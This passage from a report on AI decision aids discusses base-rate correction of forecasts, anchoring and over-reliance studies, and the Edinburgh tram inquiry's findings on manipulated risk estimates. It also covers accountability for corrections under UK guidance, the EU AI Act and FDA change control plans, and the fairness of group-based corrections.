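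von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied how this habit combines with a similar error in the model. They asked 46 British adults to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They described the base rates in words: colds were the most common human disease, influenza was common and dengue was very rare in Europe. Participants chose a disease from ten symptoms, saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their answer.

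Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two models. One model had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other's training data had class imbalance, with dengue making up about 90% of cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often. For each model, the researchers chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses so that the two models appeared equally accurate.

Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue clearly less often than a cold, so they used some of the base-rate information. But they chose influenza about as often as a cold. The balanced model moved their answers toward colds. The unbalanced model's advice roughly doubled the odds that they chose dengue rather than a cold. As the session went on, participants also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice, which suggests that they had absorbed some of the model's bias.

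When users were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. Many seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the unbalanced model's dengue diagnoses and stopped following its advice, even as their own answers shifted toward dengue. Correcting the model's base rate before users see its output would address both problems.

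The experiment is only indirect evidence about how to display probabilities. Von Felten and colleagues showed participants diagnoses rather than forecasts, and gave the base rates only in words. They also generated equal numbers of imaginary patients with each disease, so participants who ignored the stated base rates were not necessarily wrong about the cases they saw.

In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose a screen that asks users for their own estimate, shows them the AI's suggestion and its reliability, and then calculates the combined probability for them. A slider lets users see how the result changes with the starting probability. The researchers haven't yet tested the design.

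Suppose the aid gives the rail scheme only a label, "likely to finish on budget". In the past, it gave this label to 80% of the schemes that finished on budget and 30% of those that went over. Of 100 typical schemes, 30 finish on budget, and 24 of these get the label. The other 70 go over budget, and 21 of these get it too. A labelled scheme therefore has a 24 in 45 chance, or 53%, of finishing on budget. An official who ignores the base rate might think the chance is 80%.

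Combining an AI's output with the base rate is right when the output is a label but can be wrong when it is a probability. A calibrated probability of 53% already includes the 30% base rate, so a user who combines the two will correct for the base rate twice. A screen that shows both figures should make clear which is the final estimate.

### Anchoring and asking for the user's judgement first

Anchoring means keeping an estimate too close to a number one has just seen. Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people and then asked them what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The average estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

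Rastogi and colleagues argued in 2022 that AI advice can anchor people's judgments. They asked people to predict which students would pass a course, and deliberately reversed some of the AI's predictions. People with 25 seconds to decide resisted the wrong predictions more often than people with less time. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that the researchers told participants the AI was 85% accurate and arranged the practice round to confirm it. Participants therefore had good reason to follow the AI, even though it was right only 58% of the time in the test.

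Collins argues that people move too far from good advice more often than they anchor on bad advice. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. An official can still anchor on a bad figure, but a display that encourages people to resist every figure will also make them resist the good ones.

Designers often try to reduce anchoring by asking for the user's judgement before showing the forecast. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) compared this arrangement with others in an experiment with 1,096 people. Participants estimated the risk that defendants released before trial would commit another crime or miss their court date. Their scores convert to the following Brier scores, where lower is better.

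| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| People without advice | 0.281 |
| Own estimate first, then always the forecast | 0.230 |
| Own estimate first, then the forecast only when it seemed likely to help | 0.219 |
| The algorithm alone | about 0.20 |

People's estimates improved considerably when they saw the algorithm's forecast after making their own, but they moved only about a third of the way toward it. They moved much further if a second model determined when the forecast appeared, based partly on their first estimate. About 30% of the defendants in the underlying data broke their release terms. If the test cases were similar, always answering with this base rate would have given a mean squared error of about 0.21, lower than people achieved with either kind of advice.

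Asking people to commit to an answer may also make them defend it. In a small experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 50% of the time after seeing its answer. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to accept a conflicting one. Explanations of the AI's answer raised their confidence without improving their accuracy.

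The order of information may affect professionals less. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly varied whether the loan specialists saw the application or the AI's forecast first, and found no systematic effect on decisions. The specialists saw the forecast first in only a tenth of the cases, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Asking users for an estimate before they see the forecast makes most sense when they have information the aid lacks, because it records what they know before the forecast can influence them. The supplier can also use this first estimate to measure how much weight users give the aid. However, users' first estimates become less independent of the aid over time, as the drift toward dengue shows.

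### What a decisive trial would look like

None of these experiments compares a raw forecast, a corrected forecast and a side-by-side display among professionals making real decisions. Most participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. The loan specialists were professionals, but their decisions did not affect any borrowers. They could look up the overall repayment rate, but every forecast they saw already accounted for it, so the experiment did not compare raw forecasts with corrected ones.

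A trial would work well where outcomes arrive quickly and don't depend on the decision. A highways authority could use road repairs it has already approved. For each repair, an official would see the aid's estimate of the chance that the work will go over budget, then decide whether to set aside extra money. The authority would learn the final cost within months, whatever the official decided. If it used funding decisions instead, it would never see the outcomes of the rejected schemes.

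The authority would randomly assign each official to one of four displays:

- the raw forecast
- the corrected forecast, labelled as corrected
- both forecasts, with the base rate and the reason for the correction
- a message stating whether the corrected forecast is above the point at which extra money is worthwhile.

Each official should keep the same display throughout, because someone who switches can carry over what they learned from one display to another. An overstated display should be tested in a laboratory experiment with volunteers, not in a trial where officials need to rely on the figures.

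The main measure should be the total cost of the officials' mistakes, counting both money set aside unnecessarily and overruns with no reserve to cover them. The researchers should also ask a random subset of officials for their own estimate before they see the forecast. This would show how much weight officials give each display without changing the task for the rest.

The trial needs to run long enough for officials to see outcomes and adapt. Halfway through, the authority could replace the aid with a newer model and refit the correction. Officials who had learned to discount the old raw forecasts might keep discounting even if the new model's forecasts were no longer optimistic. Those who had seen corrected forecasts should have less to relearn. This would be a practical advantage of correcting first, but a short experiment can't measure it.

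Detecting a difference as large as the one among the loan specialists (74% correct decisions against 70%) would take about 2,000 decisions for each display. More would be needed in practice, because decisions by the same official tend to be similar. A single authority might need several years to collect enough decisions, but a group of authorities using the same aid could do it in one year.

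## Who is accountable for a correction

Different parties can make the several decisions behind a corrected figure. If the figure is badly wrong, the official can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the company that trained the model, and that company can say it never saw the case. Authorities that share an AI aid have to agree on who may change its correction.

### The decisions inside a correction

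Five parties could take part in a correction: the developer that trains the model, the supplier that builds the aid around it, the organisation that deploys the aid, a regulator, and the user. One company may be both developer and supplier. The table lists a suggested owner for each decision.

| Decision | Suitable owner | What goes wrong if nobody owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Which reference class to use | Deploying organisation, before it sees the effect on any case | Each user picks the class that favours their case |
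| Which data to collect | Deploying organisation, with an outside check | The correction rests on whichever outcomes people happened to record |
| How strong to make the correction | Supplier measures the bias; deploying organisation approves the result | Several parties each add some caution, and nobody knows the total |
| When to refit it | Supplier, with a duty on the developer to announce changes to the model | A correction for an old model stays in place for a new one |
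| When to waive it | Someone in the deploying organisation outside the project team | The team argues its own correction down to zero |

Whoever is accountable for a correction should have the necessary information and gain nothing from a particular answer, but few parties meet both conditions. The developer knows when the model changes but has no record of how a ministry's railway projects turned out. The supplier knows how to fit a correction but may prefer data that make the aid look accurate. The ministry has the record of outcomes and pays for the mistakes, but its project teams want approval for their schemes. A regulator has no scheme to promote, and although it can't choose a reference class for every aid, it can require suppliers to test their corrections on past cases and publish the results.

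Users know most about the case and often have the most to gain from a favourable figure, so they should be able to ask for a waiver of the correction but not grant themselves one. An official who thinks a corrected 50% is too low can still use 60% and record the reason, which leaves the correction in place for the next case.

### How British government divides the work

The UK's rules for project estimates already split these decisions. HM Treasury sets the rule and the default percentages, the organisation proposing a project supplies its own record of errors, and other officials review the business case before someone approves it. Departments can write more detailed guidance for their own field, as the Department for Transport has, but a group of chief economists from across government must review it.

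The split prevents a department from exempting itself by claiming that its estimators are realistic. However, bodies without records can use the defaults, which gives some of them a reason not to keep records. If a council's past projects overran by 80% and the default uplift is 66%, the council can make its next project look cheaper by not compiling the figures. The Treasury could weaken this incentive by setting the defaults high enough that most organisations would benefit from having their own evidence. A supplier of AI aids with a poor record has the same reason not to measure it.

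The rule is weakest where officials judge how much of the risk they have prevented. For HS2, the high-speed railway from London, government officials started from the highest suggested adjustment and reduced it as they mapped risks and planned ways to mitigate them. An LSE blog post argued that this let optimism back into the estimate.

Rule-makers can also neglect their part. Flyvbjerg told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2018) that the official guidance was confusing and out of date. Scottish guidance from 2003 allowed planners to reduce the uplift as they analysed risks in more detail. Flyvbjerg's own 2004 guidance for the Department for Transport required firm empirical evidence for a reduction. In 2006 the department issued a table that lowered the rail uplift from 66% to 40% and then to 6% as planning advanced. The 6% matched Mott MacDonald's 2002 target for well-managed projects, but the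 table assumed it for every rail project at that stage. The department didn't state what risk of overrun remained with that uplift.

Flyvbjerg preferred a mechanical rule for reducing uplifts once a project is under way. When a project has spent 30% of its budget, officials remove 30% of the uplift, so some allowance remains until the whole budget is spent. He accepted that this is somewhat arbitrary, but it leaves the project team nothing to argue about. He was defending his own guidance, though the tram project gives his argument some support.

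### The Edinburgh tram

The City of Edinburgh Council owned the tram project but lacked the expertise to build it, so it gave the job to tie Limited, a company it wholly owned. Scottish ministers contributed £500 million of the £545 million budget, and the council paid the rest and carried the whole risk of an overrun.

The company's 44% uplift in 2005 was too low even by the guidance then available. Under the 2004 figures for rail, limiting the risk of overrun to 20% required a 57% uplift. The funding was only 54% above the base estimate, so applying the correct uplift would have shown that the money might not be enough. The company instead claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within the funding.

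The uplift was supposed to counter the team's optimism, but the team members responsible for individual risks then reduced it. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, each of them judged how well they had dealt with their own risk, and the company averaged these judgements to decide how much of the uplift to remove.

By 2007 the company had dropped the uplift. It trusted its risk management, and it argued that it had been especially cautious because it had set its risk allowance to be enough nine times in ten, when eight in ten was more usual. But the company calculated that allowance by simulation from its own staff's estimates of each risk, so if those estimates were too low, the allowance was too. For moving underground pipes and cables, the allowance was about £11.5 million, less than a quarter of the eventual overrun.

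The next table applies the 2004 uplifts to the company's final estimate, using costs from the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*.

| Figure | £ million |
|---|---|
| Base estimate in the 2007 business case | 449 |
| Base estimate plus the company's risk allowance | 498 |
| Budget | 545 |
| Base estimate plus the median rail uplift (40%) | 629 |
| Base estimate plus the 80th-percentile rail uplift (57%) | 705 |
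| Final cost of a shorter line | 836 |

The budget allowed for a 21% overrun. More than half of the rail projects in the 2004 data had overrun by more than that, so an outside view would have put the chance of staying within budget below 50%. The final cost was well above even the 80th percentile. It includes some items that the base estimate probably left out, such as the cost of extra borrowing, and the council itself reported £776.7 million. But it paid for a shorter line than planned, which opened in 2014, almost three years late, and stopped at York Place in the city centre instead of continuing to Newhaven. The inquiry expected the total to exceed £1 billion with the later extension.

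After dropping the uplift, the company began to cut the risk allowance as well. By February 2008, the expected cost of the works had risen by about £18.7 million. A senior manager had the allowance lowered by the same amount, from £49 million to £30 million, so the total stayed at £498 million. The risk manager objected by email that the risk "has not actually been transferred or closed", but made the change. Around the same time, the company switched from the 90% level to the 80% level, which was worth about £3 million. The inquiry found no written record that anyone had told the council about this.

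In May, just after signing the main contract, managers told the risk manager to take out another £1.3 million. Changing one risk in the spreadsheet would have altered the others, so he typed fixed numbers over the formulas. In an email, he told colleagues that this would help get the result past the council and added, "I doubt they will notice what I have done". None of the senior staff who received the email objected. The sum was tiny beside the eventual overrun, but council officials now had a manually altered figure that looked like the output of a risk model. Users of an AI aid could be misled in the same way if someone overwrote its probability and left the label "model forecast" above it.

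Several people could have stopped this. Council officials below director level wanted outside consultants to review the risks, and in September 2007 the council selected Turner & Townsend. The council's own company objected strongly, and the council's directors settled for a shorter review by a central government team. The council's chief executive favoured a "one family" approach, in which the council rarely challenged its company. When one finance official did challenge it, her directors asked her not to attend future meetings.

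Scottish ministers had also withdrawn from overseeing the project. A new government took office in May 2007 after promising to cancel the tram, but lost a parliamentary vote on it. The government kept paying the grant but scaled back the role of Transport Scotland, the agency that had asked for a higher uplift. Transport Scotland gave up its seat on the project board and didn't examine the final business case. The project had a "senior responsible owner", who should have been accountable for delivery, but he thought his role covered only running the trams once they were built. Nobody filled the role for the construction phase until seven months after the company signed the contract.

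The inquiry mainly blamed the overrun on the company's decision to sign a contract before the design was finished, on terms that left the council to pay for changes. Dropping the uplift did not cause most of it. The inquiry accepted that a better risk estimate would still have fallen far short of the final cost, and that nobody can know what the council would have done with one. But councillors would have had the chance to renegotiate, shorten the line or abandon it.

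The inquiry recommended that outside experts review the risk assessment and report directly to the project's owner, early enough to affect the decision to sign the contract. If a business case assumes that some work will be finished before signing and it isn't, the owner should wait or approve a new business case. An organisation using an AI aid could treat waivers the same way. If it waives a correction because the ground survey is due to be complete by June, and the survey is late, it should restore the correction in July.

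The inquiry also asked ministers to consider allowing damages against people who knowingly mislead a council, and making it a crime to supply misleading reports, with no need to prove intent. Damages would have been a suitable remedy for the altered spreadsheet. The criminal offence might do harm, because estimators who fear prosecution for an honest mistake have a reason to add a large hidden margin to every figure.

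### Reporting on past forecasts

An inquiry that reports years after the money was spent is a slow way to hold forecasters to account. By contrast, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK government's official forecasts of the economy and public finances, must by law assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts at least once a year.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines forecasts for the financial year 2024–25 made roughly one, two and five years ahead. In March 2024, the OBR expected the government to borrow £87 billion, but it borrowed £152 billion. Tax and other receipts matched the forecast, but spending was much higher, partly because inflation and interest rates stayed high and partly because a new government raised departmental budgets.

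The Office for Budget Responsibility separates forecast errors caused by shocks that nobody could have forecast, later changes in government policy, weaknesses that better models or data could have avoided, and plain mistakes. Only some of these errors justify changing a correction. If a rail scheme goes over budget because ministers added two stations, the aid may have forecast the original scheme well. Forecasters can also use the classification to excuse their errors, since almost any failure can pass for a shock, so an outsider should check a sample of the classifications.

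A forecast can also look accurate because its errors cancel out. In a 2020 scenario, the OBR greatly underestimated both spending and receipts for 2024–25, but the two errors roughly offset each other in the borrowing figure. The same can happen with a corrected aid. Its 50% estimate for road repairs could be right on average but too low for resurfacing jobs and too high for drainage jobs.

For an AI aid, a yearly report on the same lines would contain:

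- every forecast whose outcome was due that year, including those whose outcomes nobody recorded
- the accuracy of the raw forecast, the corrected forecast, the base rate and the figure the official finally used, both overall and for each main type of case
- the reasons for the largest misses, separating changes to the project from errors by the aid and errors in the correction
- every waiver, with the names of the people who requested and approved it, and how the case turned out
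- the changes planned for the next year, and who will make them.

The waivers may be the most useful part, since few organisations could otherwise check whether their waivers turned out to be justified. If an authority waived the correction for 40 schemes and 30 of them went over budget, the next project manager to ask for a waiver would need a very good reason.

The OBR chose which of its forecasts to evaluate. For the five-year comparison, it used its July 2020 scenario instead of its last official forecast, because it made that forecast in March 2020, before it understood the scale of the pandemic. The choice was sensible and the OBR explained it, but a supplier with the same freedom could leave out its worst month. The deploying organisation should decide in advance which forecasts to evaluate. It should also publish the data, as the OBR does in spreadsheets with its report, so that others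 can repeat the calculation.

This kind of accountability carries no penalty. It works only if someone reads the report and has the power to replace the aid or change the correction.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or college applications. A forecast of whether a railway will finish on budget is not on the list, so the main duties below would not protect the official in the rail example, even in an EU country.

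The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. Deployers use it in their work. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout the system's life, but the Act sets no minimum score. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Providers must also give deployers enough information to interpret the output and use it properly.

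Providers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's performance, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

A deployer or another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the system's original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose.

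The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for those uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, a buyer who wants a supplier to declare the accuracy of a corrected forecast therefore has to put that in the contract.

The Act has no separate rules for post-hoc corrections, so how it treats them is a matter of interpretation. If a provider builds the correction into the system before selling it, the natural reading is that the correction is part of the system. The provider should then declare the accuracy of the figure users see, since they could learn little about it from a score for the raw forecast.

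A correction added by the deployer is harder to classify. Suppose a bank buys a credit aid and lowers all the aid's repayment probabilities to match how often its own customers repay. If the provider planned for this change and described how to make it, the bank is probably using the system as intended. If the provider did neither, and the change makes the provider's declared accuracy wrong, the bank may now count as the provider. Both sides could avoid this uncertainty by agreeing in advance which adjustments the bank may make and how it must test them.

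Whether suppliers must tell users about a correction is also open to argument, since a supplier could say that the corrected figure is the system's output and that users can interpret it without seeing the intermediate steps. Suppliers have good reason to disclose the correction even if a court would not require it, because a loan officer who doesn't know that a figure has already been lowered may misinterpret it and lower it again.

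EU data protection law already applies to some decision aids. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. The court held that producing such a score can itself count as an automated decision about a person if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender has the final say. A supplier that corrects probabilities about people could also fall under the rules on automated decisions if its customers nearly always follow those probabilities.

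### Medical software

Regulators of medical software have dealt with later changes more directly. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. It can then make those changes without a new application, provided it keeps to the plan. Congress wrote this into law in 2022.

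A plan of this kind could cover refitting a correction. Suppose a hospital aid estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its manufacturer calibrated it where 5% of patients developed the condition. In a hospital where 10% do, adjusting for the higher base rate raises a 20% forecast to about 35%. If doctors start treatment at 30%, the adjustment leads them to treat a patient they otherwise would not. The manufacturer could ask for approval to make such adjustments for hospitals with rates between, say, 3% and 12%, provided it first tests each one on a minimum number of local cases.

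If a hospital makes its own adjustment outside the plan, the manufacturer's evidence no longer supports the figure on the screen, and the FDA's approval does not cover the hospital's version. Before changing anything, the hospital should decide who will be accountable for the result and ask the manufacturer whether it will still support the aid.

The idea would also suit aids that no regulator approves. A transport ministry and its supplier could agree that the supplier may refit the correction after 200 new outcomes, but needs the ministry's approval to change it by more than ten percentage points. The supplier could then make routine updates quickly, while the ministry would still have to approve any change large enough to alter many decisions.

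### Base rates for groups of people

In 2020, the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic, and teachers submitted the grades they thought their pupils would have earned. These grades were higher than past results, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, adjusted them using each school's record. About four in ten A-level grades ended up lower than the teachers' estimates. A strong pupil could lose a top grade because earlier pupils at the same school had not earned one. After several days of protest, the government let pupils keep their teachers' grade if it was higher.

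Ofqual corrected for a real bias, in a known direction, using data from similar cases. The same method would have been unremarkable for railways, but pupils, unlike railways, have a claim to be judged on their own merits. Ofqual's correction also made pupils answer for other people's results, whereas the Green Book's rule makes an organisation answer for its own past errors.

The conflict can arise even when the statistics are sound. Suppose an aid gives each of 200 applicants for a training course a 70% chance of completing it. The applicants come from two districts of 100 each, and 80 would complete the course in one district and 60 in the other. The forecast is right on average but wrong for each district. Correcting it to 80% and 60% makes it calibrated for both and improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20.

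If the college admitted anyone with at least a 65% chance of finishing, it would accept every applicant before the correction. After the correction, it would reject everyone from the second district, including the 60 who would have finished. The rejection rate among applicants who would have finished would then be zero in one district and 100% in the other.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that better modelling can't fully remove this kind of conflict. When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect forecast can't be calibrated within each group and also have equal average scores across groups, both for people who will succeed and for people who won't. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

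The main argument for correcting by group is that ignoring a real difference also harms people. The uncorrected forecast treats all applicants alike, so if the course has only 100 places, some people from the first district lose places to others who are less likely to finish. Those who drop out may be left with debts. In medicine, ignoring a difference in how common a disease is can lead to unnecessary treatment in one group and missed cases in another. Supporters add that every forecast compares a person with others, since exam results and work history also place an applicant in a reference class.

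Opponents reply that people can change their work history, or at least had some part in it, but can't change where they grew up. Group records may also reflect past treatment. If applicants from the second district drop out because the last bus leaves before the evening class ends, lowering their forecasts penalizes them for the bus schedule. Once the college stops admitting them, it can't collect new outcomes that might show improvement. The choice of group is also partly arbitrary, because the same applicant belongs to a district, an age group and a school year, each with its own base rate.

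The group difference may not predict what matters, as with the race-adjusted lung equations described earlier. A supplier should therefore have to show that a group correction improves forecasts on new cases before anyone debates whether it is fair. The supplier should also look for the cause of the difference. If travel explains it, the aid could use each applicant's journey instead of their district, and the college could change the class hours.

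Accuracy alone doesn't settle whether a correction should be made. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, although sex helps to predict claims. Insurers then had to charge men and women with the same driving record the same price, and some women paid more as a result. The ruling was a judgement about equal treatment, which neither an actuary nor a software supplier has the authority to make.

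Legislators should decide which characteristics nobody may use. Within those limits, the deploying organisation should decide whether to correct by group, and publish its reasons after hearing from the people affected. The supplier should report how the correction affects accuracy and each group's errors. Applicants should be able to find out if their group's record lowered their score, and to have someone with the power to change the decision consider evidence about them personally. A college that can't offer this review shouldn't reject anyone because of a group correction.
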